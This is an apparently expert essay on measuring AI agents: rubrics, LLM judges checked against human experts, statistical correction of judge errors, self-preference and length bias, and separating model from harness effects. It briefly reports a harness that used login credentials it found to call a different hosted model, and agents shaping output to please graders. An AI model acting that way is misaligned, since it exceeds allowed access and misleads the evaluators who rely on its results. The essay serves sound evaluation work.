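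BankerToolBench gets some of the benefits of both task-specific and shared criteria. Each criterion is written for a particular task but belongs to one of six shared categories, such as technical correctness or internal consistency. These categories let Lau and colleagues see that GPT-5.4 was best at following instructions, while Claude Opus 4.6 was best at making work presentable to clients.

It is cheaper to have a model write the criteria, as Odysseys does, with an average of 6.1 per task, but the evidence so far favours experts. *RubricBench* (2026) found that 17.9% of the criteria in model-written rubrics had the lowest rating for necessity, a higher share than in human-written ones. The best automatic method, which started from general criteria written by people, recovered only 53.8% of what people had included. *LH-Bench* (Gupta, 2026) also found that model judges were more reliable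 with expert guidance than with model-written rubrics alone.

Some rubrics draw on work experts have already done. DeepResearch Bench II bases each of its 130 research tasks on a published review article, which the agent isn't allowed to read. Its 9,287 criteria, about 71 per task, test whether the agent reaches the article's findings independently. Claude Opus 5 leads with 56.1%, according to Mercor.

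A missing criterion can reverse the verdict. In one RubricBench example, the task was impossible as stated. The human-written rubric required answers to point this out, so an answer that only looked complete failed. The same answer passed under the model-written rubric, which checked for things like particular software libraries. A team that uses a model to draft criteria should therefore have an expert add any essential ones it missed, then test the rubric on a few polished answers that the expert knows are wrong.

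## Checking that the grader is right

A grader can misapply a good rubric. If it makes mistakes equally often on every agent's work, the differences between agents mostly look smaller than they are. If its mistakes favour one agent, that agent can look better than another that is equally good. An evaluator has to compare the grader's verdicts with those of experts on the same work to find out which kind of mistake the grader makes.

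### Comparing the judge with experts

The evaluator draws a random sample of finished work from every agent in the comparison. At least two experts grade each piece independently, without knowing which agent produced it or what the model judge decided. The evaluator first measures how often the experts agree with each other. If they often disagree on whether a report offers "a workable remedy", the criterion needs rewriting, because there is no settled answer for the judge to match.

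The experts then resolve their disagreements, and the evaluator compares the judge's verdicts with the agreed ones, separately for each criterion and each agent. A judge may be reliable at checking whether a total is correct but poor at assessing whether an explanation is sound. It may also grade one agent's work more leniently than another's, which an overall average would hide. If the evaluator changes the judge's prompt to improve the match, they need to test the new prompt on work they didn't use to revise it.

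A simple percentage of agreement can flatter a judge. If 90% of reports deserve to pass, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random. For the judge that passes everything, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.9, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

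In the Harbor project, Shi and colleagues used kappa to check a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that labelled why agents failed. Two people independently labelled 200 transcripts for 12 kinds of failure, such as a wrong factual answer or a bug in an algorithm. Their kappa with each other was 0.66, and the judge's kappa with the reference labels was 0.51.

Suppose that two graders each find a certain fault in 20 of 100 transcripts. They would agree on 68 transcripts by chance. With a kappa of 0.66 they agree on about 89, and each finds 14 or 15 of the other's 20 cases. With a kappa of 0.51 they agree on about 84, and the judge finds 12 of the 20 real cases and flags 8 false ones, so its total is still right. A judge like this could be useful for estimating how common a fault is, but I wouldn't rely on it to identify which transcripts contain one.

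Agreement also varied a good deal among the 12 kinds of failure, which the combined figure doesn't show. Kappa was below 0.5 for six of them, and Shi and colleagues grouped those six as "Others" when they reported the judge's results on 6,028 transcripts.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. For that, the evaluator needs two numbers from the expert sample: the share of good work that the judge passes, $s$, and the share of bad work that it passes, $f$. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge's observed pass rate will be

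$$p = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

Suppose the judge passes 90% of good work and 20% of bad work, and its observed pass rate is 55%. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.55 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} = 0.50$$

The true rate is therefore 50%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge does better than guessing, so $s$ must be larger than $f$.

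*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low pass rates and understates high ones. In this example, the change from overstating to understating comes at a true pass rate of 67%, and an agent with a true rate of 90% would appear to pass only 83% of the time. The judge also shrinks real differences, so a true improvement of 10 points looks like 7.

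The correction adds uncertainty, because $s$ and $f$ are themselves estimates. Suppose the judge graded 200 trials and the experts labelled 50 good pieces of work and 50 bad ones. The corrected rate of 50% then has a margin of plus or minus about 14 points under Lee and colleagues' variance formula. Treating the judge's verdicts as the truth would give a margin of about 7 points, which is too narrow. More verdicts from the judge reduce the uncertainty only up to a point. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the evaluator needs about 200 expert labels to get an interval less than 10 points wide from end to end, even with unlimited verdicts.

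Choosing which work the experts label can often improve the check without adding labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad pieces of work, then using the judge's early error rates to decide which kind the experts should label more of.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not. On 164 pairs with reference labels, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others. Even a judge this accurate can overestimate how often rare events occur. If it classified 5% of pairs as similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%, because most of those pairs would have been misclassified.

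A judge that misses most faults causes the opposite problem. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of agents that handle transactions for real customers caught about a fifth of the defect patterns. If such a judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on how often it raises false alarms. The paper offers this range only as a rough illustration, because correcting the reported figure requires the detection rate for individual turns, and the paper measured the rate for defect patterns. If the judge reported no defects at all, its report would provide almost no information about the true rate.

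The same mismatch can arise with rubrics. If a task has 60 criteria and an agent has to meet all of them, a judge that correctly passes 97% of the criteria an agent has met will pass only about 16% of perfect work, assuming its errors are independent. An evaluator who reports completed tasks therefore has to measure $s$ and $f$ on whole tasks rather than on individual criteria.

### How a judge can create a harness gain

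Suppose the evaluator tries a second harness, which has the model end each trial with a polished summary. The work itself is no better, but the judge sees the summaries and now passes 30% of the bad work instead of 20%.

| | First harness | Second harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Good work that the judge passes | 90% | 90% |
| Bad work that the judge passes | 20% | 30% |
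| Observed pass rate | 55% | 60% |
| Corrected with the harness's own error rates | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with the first harness's error rates | 50% | 57% |

The second harness appears to be five points better. Running more trials would only make the evaluator more confident in this false gain. Correcting both scores with error rates from the first harness increases the false gain to seven points. The evaluator can remove it only by having experts label work from both harnesses.

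Using one set of judge error rates for both models halves the labelling. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the judge's errors depend only on whether the work is good. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the errors also depend on which model did the work. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions that have an answer key, so their true scores were known. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher.

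With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. The best method started from expert labels for each model and used the judge's verdicts only to refine them. It put the right model ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times its true size.

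The judge was too poor for any correction to work well. The difference $s - f$, which is 0.7 in the refund example, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for each model, with a confidence interval, before anyone relies on a corrected comparison. The questions were single prompts and the models are small, so the numbers won't carry over to agents, but the warning about corrected comparisons still applies, especially when a harness changes how the finished work looks.

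### How well model judges agree with people

PaperBench includes a separate test of its judge. Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared several models' verdicts with their own. They used F1, a measure that falls when a judge passes work it should fail or fails work it should pass. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49 here. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 for \$66 per paper, while o1 scored 0.84 for \$830. Grading by hand took tens of hours per paper, so o3-mini was a reasonable choice, though Starace and colleagues say it is less accurate than an expert.

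Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) report in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that five judges from different model families all scored above 0.6 on HealthBench's own test of judges. They describe these scores as within the range that HealthBench's developers consider solid.

GDPval's figures are easier to interpret because Patwardhan and colleagues also measured how often experts agreed with each other. Their automated grader, based on GPT-5, compared a model's work with a professional's and agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. The grader came close to the human level, but choosing winners at random would give about 50%. When experts disagree this often, a verdict on one task from the grader or an expert means little, and only an average over many tasks is informative.

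Judging an agent's transcript seems to be about as hard. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 transcripts from the same task, one from a successful trial and one from a failed trial. In its basic form, the judge scored the successful transcript higher about three quarters of the time. One task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The other agent also made the query faster but never checked the results on the real database, an omission that a judge has to notice in a long transcript to tell the two apart.

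### Favouring their own family

Many judges favour their own model's work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

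All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges also favoured their own model family as a whole, by 1.27 places, although that figure includes their own answers. Naming the model behind each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding the names doesn't remove it. The judges may be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and it didn't clearly change as the conversations got longer.

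Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking their judges against physicians, so their results show that the judges disagree in a predictable direction, but not which judge is right. Pombal and colleagues could check which judgments were right for coding, because their criteria were whether a program passed particular tests, and they could run the program to find out. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test when grading its own code as when grading an unrelated model's.

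That ratio overstates the practical problem. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a few errors could produce a large ratio. GPT-5's mistakes may also be harder to spot. When the researchers compared programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest group.

On HealthBench, the effect on scores was moderate. Compared with how it graded other models, GPT-5 overscored itself by about 4 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B overscored itself by nearly 11. The two Llama models did not favour themselves. The bias was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. It was also stronger on criteria that subtract points for errors. The reference was a majority vote of five judges, so these figures are less certain than those for code.

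Four points would be enough to reorder many leaderboards. In a related pattern, GDPval's grader agreed less with experts when it assessed work by OpenAI's stronger models. Harbor's judge, which runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled transcripts from that same model and two competing models, so it is worth checking the judge's agreement with people separately for each model.

### Length, style and work written for the grader

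Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after controlling for which model wrote it. For consultations the gain was between 1.66 and 3 places. Some of this may be deserved, since completeness was one of the criteria and longer answers can cover more. But completeness can't explain why, in an experiment they cite by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, long responses still got high scores when paired with unrelated questions.

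A harness often determines how much an agent writes at the end, so a judge influenced by length can skew a comparison between harnesses. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the judge's errors on long and short work that the experts rated equally good.

An agent may also produce work that suits the grader better than the user, as models did on APEX-Agents when they listed several answers. Starace and colleagues left testing PaperBench's judge on deliberately misleading submissions to future work, so the judge's F1 of 0.83 doesn't show how it would handle them.

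A team can test whether an agent's closing summary sways the judge. The team takes work that experts have graded as failing, has a model rewrite only the summary to sound confident and complete, and has the judge grade both versions. If the judge passes more of the rewritten work, the difference in pass rates is the effect of the summary. The team could then hide the summary from the judge, except on criteria about how well the agent communicates.

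### What improves a judge

Several common remedies have measured effects, and most are modest.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge each transcript 16 times instead of once | Correct comparisons rose from 74.7% to 77.4% | Kwok and colleagues |
| Combine three criteria instead of using one | 78.3% correct, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each alone | Kwok and colleagues |
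| Average over the judge's probabilities for 20 possible scores | Correct comparisons rose from 73.1% to 77.5% | Kwok and colleagues |
| Take a majority vote of five judges from different families | Accuracy the same or better, and less self-preference | Pombal and colleagues |
| Ask about one criterion per call | Slightly more self-preference than asking about all at once | Pombal and colleagues |

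Repeating a judgment reduces random error but leaves any consistent bias in place. A panel can cancel out biases that differ between judges, such as each judge favouring models from its own family, but it is unlikely to help with a preference that most of them share, such as one for longer answers. Pombal and colleagues found that including accurate judges mattered more than including many families. The criteria on which judges disagreed tended to show more self-preference, which makes them good candidates for rewriting or for grading by people.

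The result for grading one criterion per call may seem surprising, since Starace and colleagues grade that way and Anthropic recommends judging each dimension separately. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away a failure in its own output. The effect was slight, so separate calls may still be worthwhile for a long rubric, especially if the judge is from a different model family than the agents.

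None of these studies tests the "Unknown" option that Anthropic also recommends. It should help when the judge lacks information, provided that people grade those cases. If the evaluator drops them instead, an agent could benefit from leaving its work hard to check. A team can judge whether the option is worthwhile by measuring whether it improves the judge's agreement with experts and counting how many cases it sends to people.

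Access to the files is more clearly necessary, though these studies don't measure how much it improves accuracy. PaperBench's judge ranks the submitted files by relevance and reads the top ten, because the whole submission is often too long. When checking whether results match the paper, it sees the output of the fresh run. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of GDPval's 220 public tasks from automated grading because their grader had no internet access, could run only Python and struggled with some audio. A judge with access can still miss things, as Claw-Eval's judge did with safety violations.

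### Programs make mistakes too

A grading program gives the same result every time, but it can be consistently wrong, for example when its tests reject valid fixes. In March 2026, METR published a study of the opposite error, in which tests pass code that a project wouldn't accept.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review patches, or proposed code changes. Five AI models had written 296 of the patches, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. People had written the other 47, which the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch when they decided whether they would merge it into the project.

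The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50%. This is the earlier error correction with $s = 0.68$ and $f = 0$. It treats the maintainers as graders who reject about a third of good work and never accept bad work.

After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, the models' scores were still 24 points lower on average than their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with it, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem.

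The last two kinds are plainly errors by the tests. Whether it is also an error to pass a patch with poor style depends on what the score is supposed to mean. The tests check whether the software behaves correctly in certain cases, so a patch can pass and still be hard to maintain. It is therefore a mistake to read a score of 60% as the share of real problems an agent could resolve without help.

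The tests also favoured some models more than others. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar numbers of passing patches (61, 60 and 63), but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models. Someone choosing between these models by test results alone would miss that difference.

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected good patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found valid patches for only one problem. This result looks much better than that of OpenAI's audit, which found that many tests were too narrow, but OpenAI examined the tasks that were hardest for its model. With only 27 problems in METR's sample, the true share of problems for which the tests reject valid patches could be as high as about 19%.

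The study doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. A team that wants to know how much of an agent's code it could use should have its own reviewers grade a sample of passing patches from each agent it is considering.

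## Separating the model's gain from the harness's gain

If a team changes its model and harness at the same time and its score rises from 40% to 66%, the team can't tell how much each change contributed. To find out, it also has to test the new model in the old harness and the old model in the new harness. Researchers call this a crossed design, because every model runs in every harness on the same tasks.

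### Two models in two harnesses

In an invented example, the four agents get these scores:

| | Old harness | New harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 40% | 48% |
| New model | 52% | 66% |

The total gain is 26 points. If the team changes the model first, the score goes from 40% to 52%, so the model gets credit for 12 points and the harness for the other 14. If it changes the harness first, the harness gets 8 points and the model gets 18. Neither order is more correct. Averaging the credits from both orders gives the model 15 points and the harness 11.

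The order matters because the new model and the new harness work especially well together. The new model alone adds 12 points and the new harness alone adds 8, which would bring the score to 60%. The actual score is 66%, and the extra 6 points are the interaction:

$$66 - 52 - 48 + 40 = 6$$

Averaging gives half of the interaction to the model and half to the harness. This split is only a convention, and it can mislead a team that plans to make just one of the changes. If the team keeps its old harness, the new model adds 12 points, not the averaged 15.

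The scores of 40% and 66% can't produce this split by themselves. Let $a$ be the score of the new model in the old harness and $b$ the score of the old model in the new harness. Then

$$\text{model} = 13 + \frac{a-b}{2}, \qquad \text{harness} = 13 - \frac{a-b}{2}, \qquad \text{interaction} = 106 - a - b$$

If $a$ were 62 and $b$ were 44, the model would account for 22 points of the rise from 40% to 66% and the harness for 4, with no interaction. If $a$ were 44 and $b$ were 62, the harness would account for 22 points and the model for 4. The team would see the same total rise in both cases.

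An interaction can also be negative, for example when a harness helps a weak model more than a strong one. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared two coding harnesses using results from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The more elaborate one, SWE-agent, beat mini-SWE-agent by 9.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 4.1 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The gap shrank partly because a stronger model leaves fewer failures for a harness to fix, but SWE-agent also eliminated a smaller share of them, about 12% with the newer model compared with 20% with the older one.

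### How much of the split could be chance

Suppose the team ran 100 tasks with one trial each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass rate $s$ on $n$ tasks as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

This is about 5 points for each of the four scores. If the four sets of results are independent, the errors combine as follows:

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
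| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model, averaged over both orders | 15 | 5 | 5 to 25 |
| Harness, averaged over both orders | 11 | 5 | 1 to 21 |
| Interaction | 6 | 10 | −13 to 25 |

The interaction has twice the standard error because it counts all four scores at full weight, while each averaged effect counts them at half weight. Both changes probably helped, although the evidence for the harness is weak. The team can't conclude that the changes interact. It also can't conclude that the model contributed more than the harness, because the 4-point difference between their effects has a standard error of about 7 points.

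The team can usually get narrower intervals from the same data by comparing the agents task by task. A task that defeats one agent tends to defeat the others too, so the four sets of results aren't really independent. To measure the interaction, for example, the team would calculate it separately for each task, as

$$d_i = y_i^{\text{new, new}} - y_i^{\text{new, old}} - y_i^{\text{old, new}} + y_i^{\text{old, old}}$$

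where $y_i$ is 1 if the agent passed task $i$ and 0 if it failed, and the labels give the model and then the harness. The average of the $d_i$ is still 6 points, but its standard error now comes from how much the $d_i$ vary. A task that all four agents fail has a $d_i$ of zero, however hard it is.

For two agents, A and B, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

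where $r$ is the correlation between their results across tasks. If $r$ is 0.5, the error falls from about 7 points to 5. This seems to be a typical reduction. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the error of a paired difference is about the same as the error of one model's own score. If every pair of agents in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the averaged effects would have errors of about 3.5 points and the interaction about 7. The interaction would still not be established.

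An agent can pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next by luck. Comparing agents task by task doesn't remove this luck, but repeated trials reduce it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang found that the smallest difference a typical comparison could detect was 11 points. Either pairing the results by task or averaging over repeated answers lowered it to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

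### Splitting up a larger experiment

The same method works for any number of models and harnesses. Wang, Zhao and Ding, whose *MedicalHarness* supplied the definition of a harness as three procedures, write the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $\sigma$ as

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is model $m$'s average over all harnesses minus $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is harness $h$'s average over all models minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the average score of model $m$ with harness $h$ minus $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h$. The residual $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the score of a single run minus that pair's average.

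To see how much each part matters overall, the researchers square its values and add them up over all models, harnesses and runs. If every pair has the same number of runs, the four sums add up exactly to the total variation in scores:

$$SS_{\text{total}} = SS_{\text{model}} + SS_{\text{harness}} + SS_{\text{interaction}} + SS_{\text{run}}$$

Dividing each sum by the total gives its share of the variance.

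An effect's share of the variance can differ from its share of the gain. In the two-by-two example, $\mu$ is 51.5. The new model averages 7.5 points above it, the new harness averages 5.5 above it, and each pair's score differs by 1.5 from what those effects predict. When these differences are squared, the model accounts for 63% of the variance, the harness for 34% and the interaction for 3%, although the interaction contributed 6 of the 26 points gained. With one run per pair, the interaction can't be separated from random variation between runs, so a crossed design needs repeated runs.

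### Five models in five harnesses

Wang, Zhao and Ding published such an experiment in October 2026. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and ZeroClaw) on 107 medical tasks. Each agent attempted each task three times, for 8,025 trials in all.

There were four kinds of tasks. In 32 of them, the agent had to choose medical calculators and apply them to a patient's record. In another 23, it had to answer a question about a history of 70 to 100 consultations. The rest were 28 data workflows, such as finding every clinical trial a patient could join, and 24 browser tasks, such as resolving an insurance denial.

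All the harnesses used the same copies of the models on the researchers' own servers, and each trial had a one-hour limit. The researchers checked each harness's network traffic before admitting it to the study. One candidate, Moltis, had found login credentials on the machine and was answering with a different model hosted elsewhere. Without that check, the effect of changing the model would have looked like an effect of the harness.

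| Share of variance | Calculation | Patient history | Data workflows | Browser | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 73% | 47% | 36% | 73% | 58% |
| Harness | 5% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Interaction | 10% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Run-to-run | 12% | 13% | 40% | 8% | 18% |

The harness mattered most on the patient-history tasks, where an agent has to find one fact in a record too long to read at once. On the data workflows, luck mattered more than the model. Even the best agent completed only about 10% of them, so one or two extra successes could change an agent's score substantially.

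The researchers attribute about a quarter of the variance to the harness and its interaction with the model combined. That is probably too high, because luck also makes some model-harness pairs look better matched than they are. By the usual analysis-of-variance calculation, run-to-run variation alone would produce an apparent interaction of about 6%, half of the measured 12%. Correcting for this would bring the combined share down to about a sixth. On the data workflows, chance alone would produce an interaction of nearly 13%, and the measured one is 14%, so there is little evidence of any interaction there. The evidence is much stronger on the patient-history and browser tasks.

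No harness was best for every model. The leading harness was clearly ahead of the next one in only 2 of the 20 combinations of model and task type, both with GPT-OSS-120B running in Claude Code. That model completed 26% of the browser tasks in Claude Code and at most 3% in any other harness.

One design decision in Hermes affected two models differently. Hermes hides the browser tools behind a search function, and GPT-OSS-120B used the browser in only 3 of 24 trials. When the researchers turned the search off, the model used the browser in all 24 but still completed none of the tasks. The same change raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score from 17% to 50% on 12 browser tasks.

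A model-harness pair can also suit one kind of task and not another. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), Kimi in Codex did worse on a set of SWE-bench tasks than the separate averages for Kimi and Codex would predict, but better than predicted on LOCA-Bench. Averaging over benchmarks can cancel out such differences, so it is worth calculating the interaction separately for each one.

The shares also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. On the patient-history tasks, changing the harness moved scores less than changing the model across all five models, but more across just the three main ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model, but they limit this claim to long tasks and models of similar strength, and similar models leave little variation for the model's share. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García,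 Alampara and colleagues, 2026) attributes only 1.5% of the explained variance to the harness, but the study covered only two simple harnesses. Researchers who report a share should therefore list the models and harnesses they compared. They should also give the formula, because some formulas leave out the interaction, as Shi and colleagues' did when they estimated model and harness effects in the Harbor project.

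### Whether the agent answers at all

A harness can raise a score by getting the model to answer more questions, without making its answers any better. For tasks that require an answer, the average score is

$$\bar{y} = r \times q$$

where $r$ is the share of trials that end with an answer and $q$ is the average score of those answers.

Wang, Zhao and Ding compared answer rates and scores across harnesses on the calculation and patient-history tasks. To compare scores fairly, they used only questions that a model had answered in every harness. In 9 of 10 combinations of model and task type, the answer rate varied more across harnesses than the score did. Qwen, for example, answered between 46% and 100% of the calculation tasks, depending on the harness. On the questions it answered in all five, its average score ranged only from 0.10 to 0.16. In ZeroClaw, Qwen ran out of time in 50 of 96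 trials.

The questions answered under every harness may be easier than the rest, so harnesses could differ more on hard ones. Some of the gap in answer rates comes from the time limit. On calculation tasks, the rates differed by an average of 49 points after 15 minutes and 29 points after an hour, so a faster harness might lose much of its lead if every agent had longer to work.

The grader also has to look for answers in the right place. The tasks told agents to write their answers to a file, but 14% of the answers on calculation tasks and 17% on patient-history tasks appeared only in the agent's last message. If the grader had read only the file, Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B's scores on patient histories would have fallen from 55–71% to 20–43%, and the rankings of the harnesses would have changed. Grading only the file might be right for a hospital whose software reads that file, but it would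 be the wrong way to measure how well a model reads a patient's history.

### Removing one part of a harness at a time

A crossed design compares whole harnesses, so it can't show which part of a harness made the difference. To find out, Wang, Zhao and Ding used MH-Lab, their small harness with parts they could switch off. They removed three parts, one at a time, and kept everything else the same. One part summarizes old history when the context gets full. Another lets the model keep a plan, which it sees on every turn. The third shows the model every tool directly instead of hiding them behind a search function.

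The table gives the change in the success rate, in percentage points, for two models on the patient-history and browser tasks.

| Part removed | Qwen, patient history | Qwen, browser | GPT-OSS-120B, patient history | GPT-OSS-120B, browser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of old history | −12 | −39 | +6 | −17 |
| Planning | −4 | 0 | −1 | −18 |
| Direct display of tools | −14 | 0 | −6 | −15 |

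Every drop of 12 points or more has a 95% interval that excludes zero. The smaller changes could be chance. Planning made no measurable difference to Qwen on browser tasks, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from 18% to almost 0% without it.

These effects don't add up to the harness's total contribution. For GPT-OSS-120B on browser tasks, the three drops come to 50 points, but the model scored only 18% with the complete harness. It apparently needed all three parts, so removing any one of them lowered its score almost to zero. When two parts do the same job, the sum can instead understate their contribution, because removing either one alone would make no difference.

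Removing part of the harness can also have effects that the score doesn't show. Without planning, Qwen's score on the calculation tasks fell by only about 2 points, but the number of trials without a valid submission rose from 24 to 47 out of 96. On the data workflows, removing summaries barely changed either model's success rate, because almost no trial had met the strict standard for success even with summaries. But on the tasks with a list of correct items to find, the share Qwen found fell by 29 points and the share GPT-OSS-120B found fell by 16.

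Removing part of a harness can affect results only if that part was active. At the models' normal context lengths, harnesses wrote summaries in only 2% to 5% of trials. Switching summaries off could therefore have changed the success rate by at most 5 points, which is too little to detect with so few tasks. The researchers limited each request to 65,536 tokens so that the history would fill up more often. The large drops in the table apply to agents working under that limit, and the effect should be smaller for agents that rarely fill their context. Three of the harnesses also offered tools for loading extra skills, but no model called one in any of the trials the researchers checked.

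### Extra attempts and lucky winners

A new harness can also score higher because it tries more often. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, a harness that makes five attempts, runs the task's tests on each and submits one that passes will succeed 83% of the time ($1 - 0.7^5$). The old harness would do just as well if someone ran it five times and chose an attempt in the same way. A fair comparison gives both harnesses the same number of attempts and the same access to the tests.

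Choosing a harness by its test score creates another false gain, as choosing the best of ten prompts does, and the gain grows with the number of harnesses tried. Suppose a developer tries 60 equally good harnesses, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The best of the 60 will score about 7 points above the average by luck, and that lead should disappear when the developer tests it on new tasks.

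Both problems are serious for systems that search for better harnesses automatically, because these systems make many attempts and test many candidates. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent reads the code, scores and transcripts of earlier harnesses, works out why they failed, and writes new ones. The system tests these and saves the results for the next round. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds, and the model inside the harness never changes. The transcripts seem important. On the text-classification tasks used for the search, the best harness reached 56.7% when the coding agent could read them and 41.3% when it saw only code and scores.

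| Task | Comparison | Best harness from the search | Scored on new tasks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text classification | 40.9% (best hand-designed harness) | 48.6% | Yes |
| Olympiad-level maths, average of five models | 34.1% (no retrieval of solved problems) | 38.8% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% (Terminus-KIRA) | 76.4% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% (Goose) | 37.6% | No |

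The classification result is the strongest. The harness used less than a quarter as much context as the hand-designed one, and it was still ahead by 2.9 points on nine other datasets. In maths, the search used only GPT-OSS-20B, but the harness it found also helped four other models. That harness looks up similar solved problems. Looking them up with a standard keyword search gained 3.4 of the 4.7 points, so most of the improvement came from looking up solved problems at all.

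For Terminal-Bench, the researchers searched for a harness and reported its final score on the same 89 tasks. They argue that this is common practice on that benchmark and that it has too few tasks to split into separate search and test sets. They also checked the harnesses for text copied from particular tasks. That check can catch memorized answers, but not a harness that scored highest by luck. The lead over Terminus-KIRA is 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks, and luck could easily produce a gap that small.

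### Equal budgets and new tasks

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) criticizes earlier studies for not comparing harness search with simply making more attempts, and for using the same tasks for the search and the final score. The paper tests both objections on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

Each method could make five attempts at a task. Parallel sampling makes the attempts separately and picks one. Sequential refinement shows the model a summary of its previous attempt before it tries again. Harness search rewrites a single harness shared by all the tasks after each round, while per-task harness revision rewrites the harness separately for each task. When the tests were available, the methods could use them to improve and to check whether an attempt had succeeded.

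| Method | Success without access to the tests | Tasks solved at least once with access to the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt in the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness search | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Per-task harness revision | 71.8% | 85.6% |

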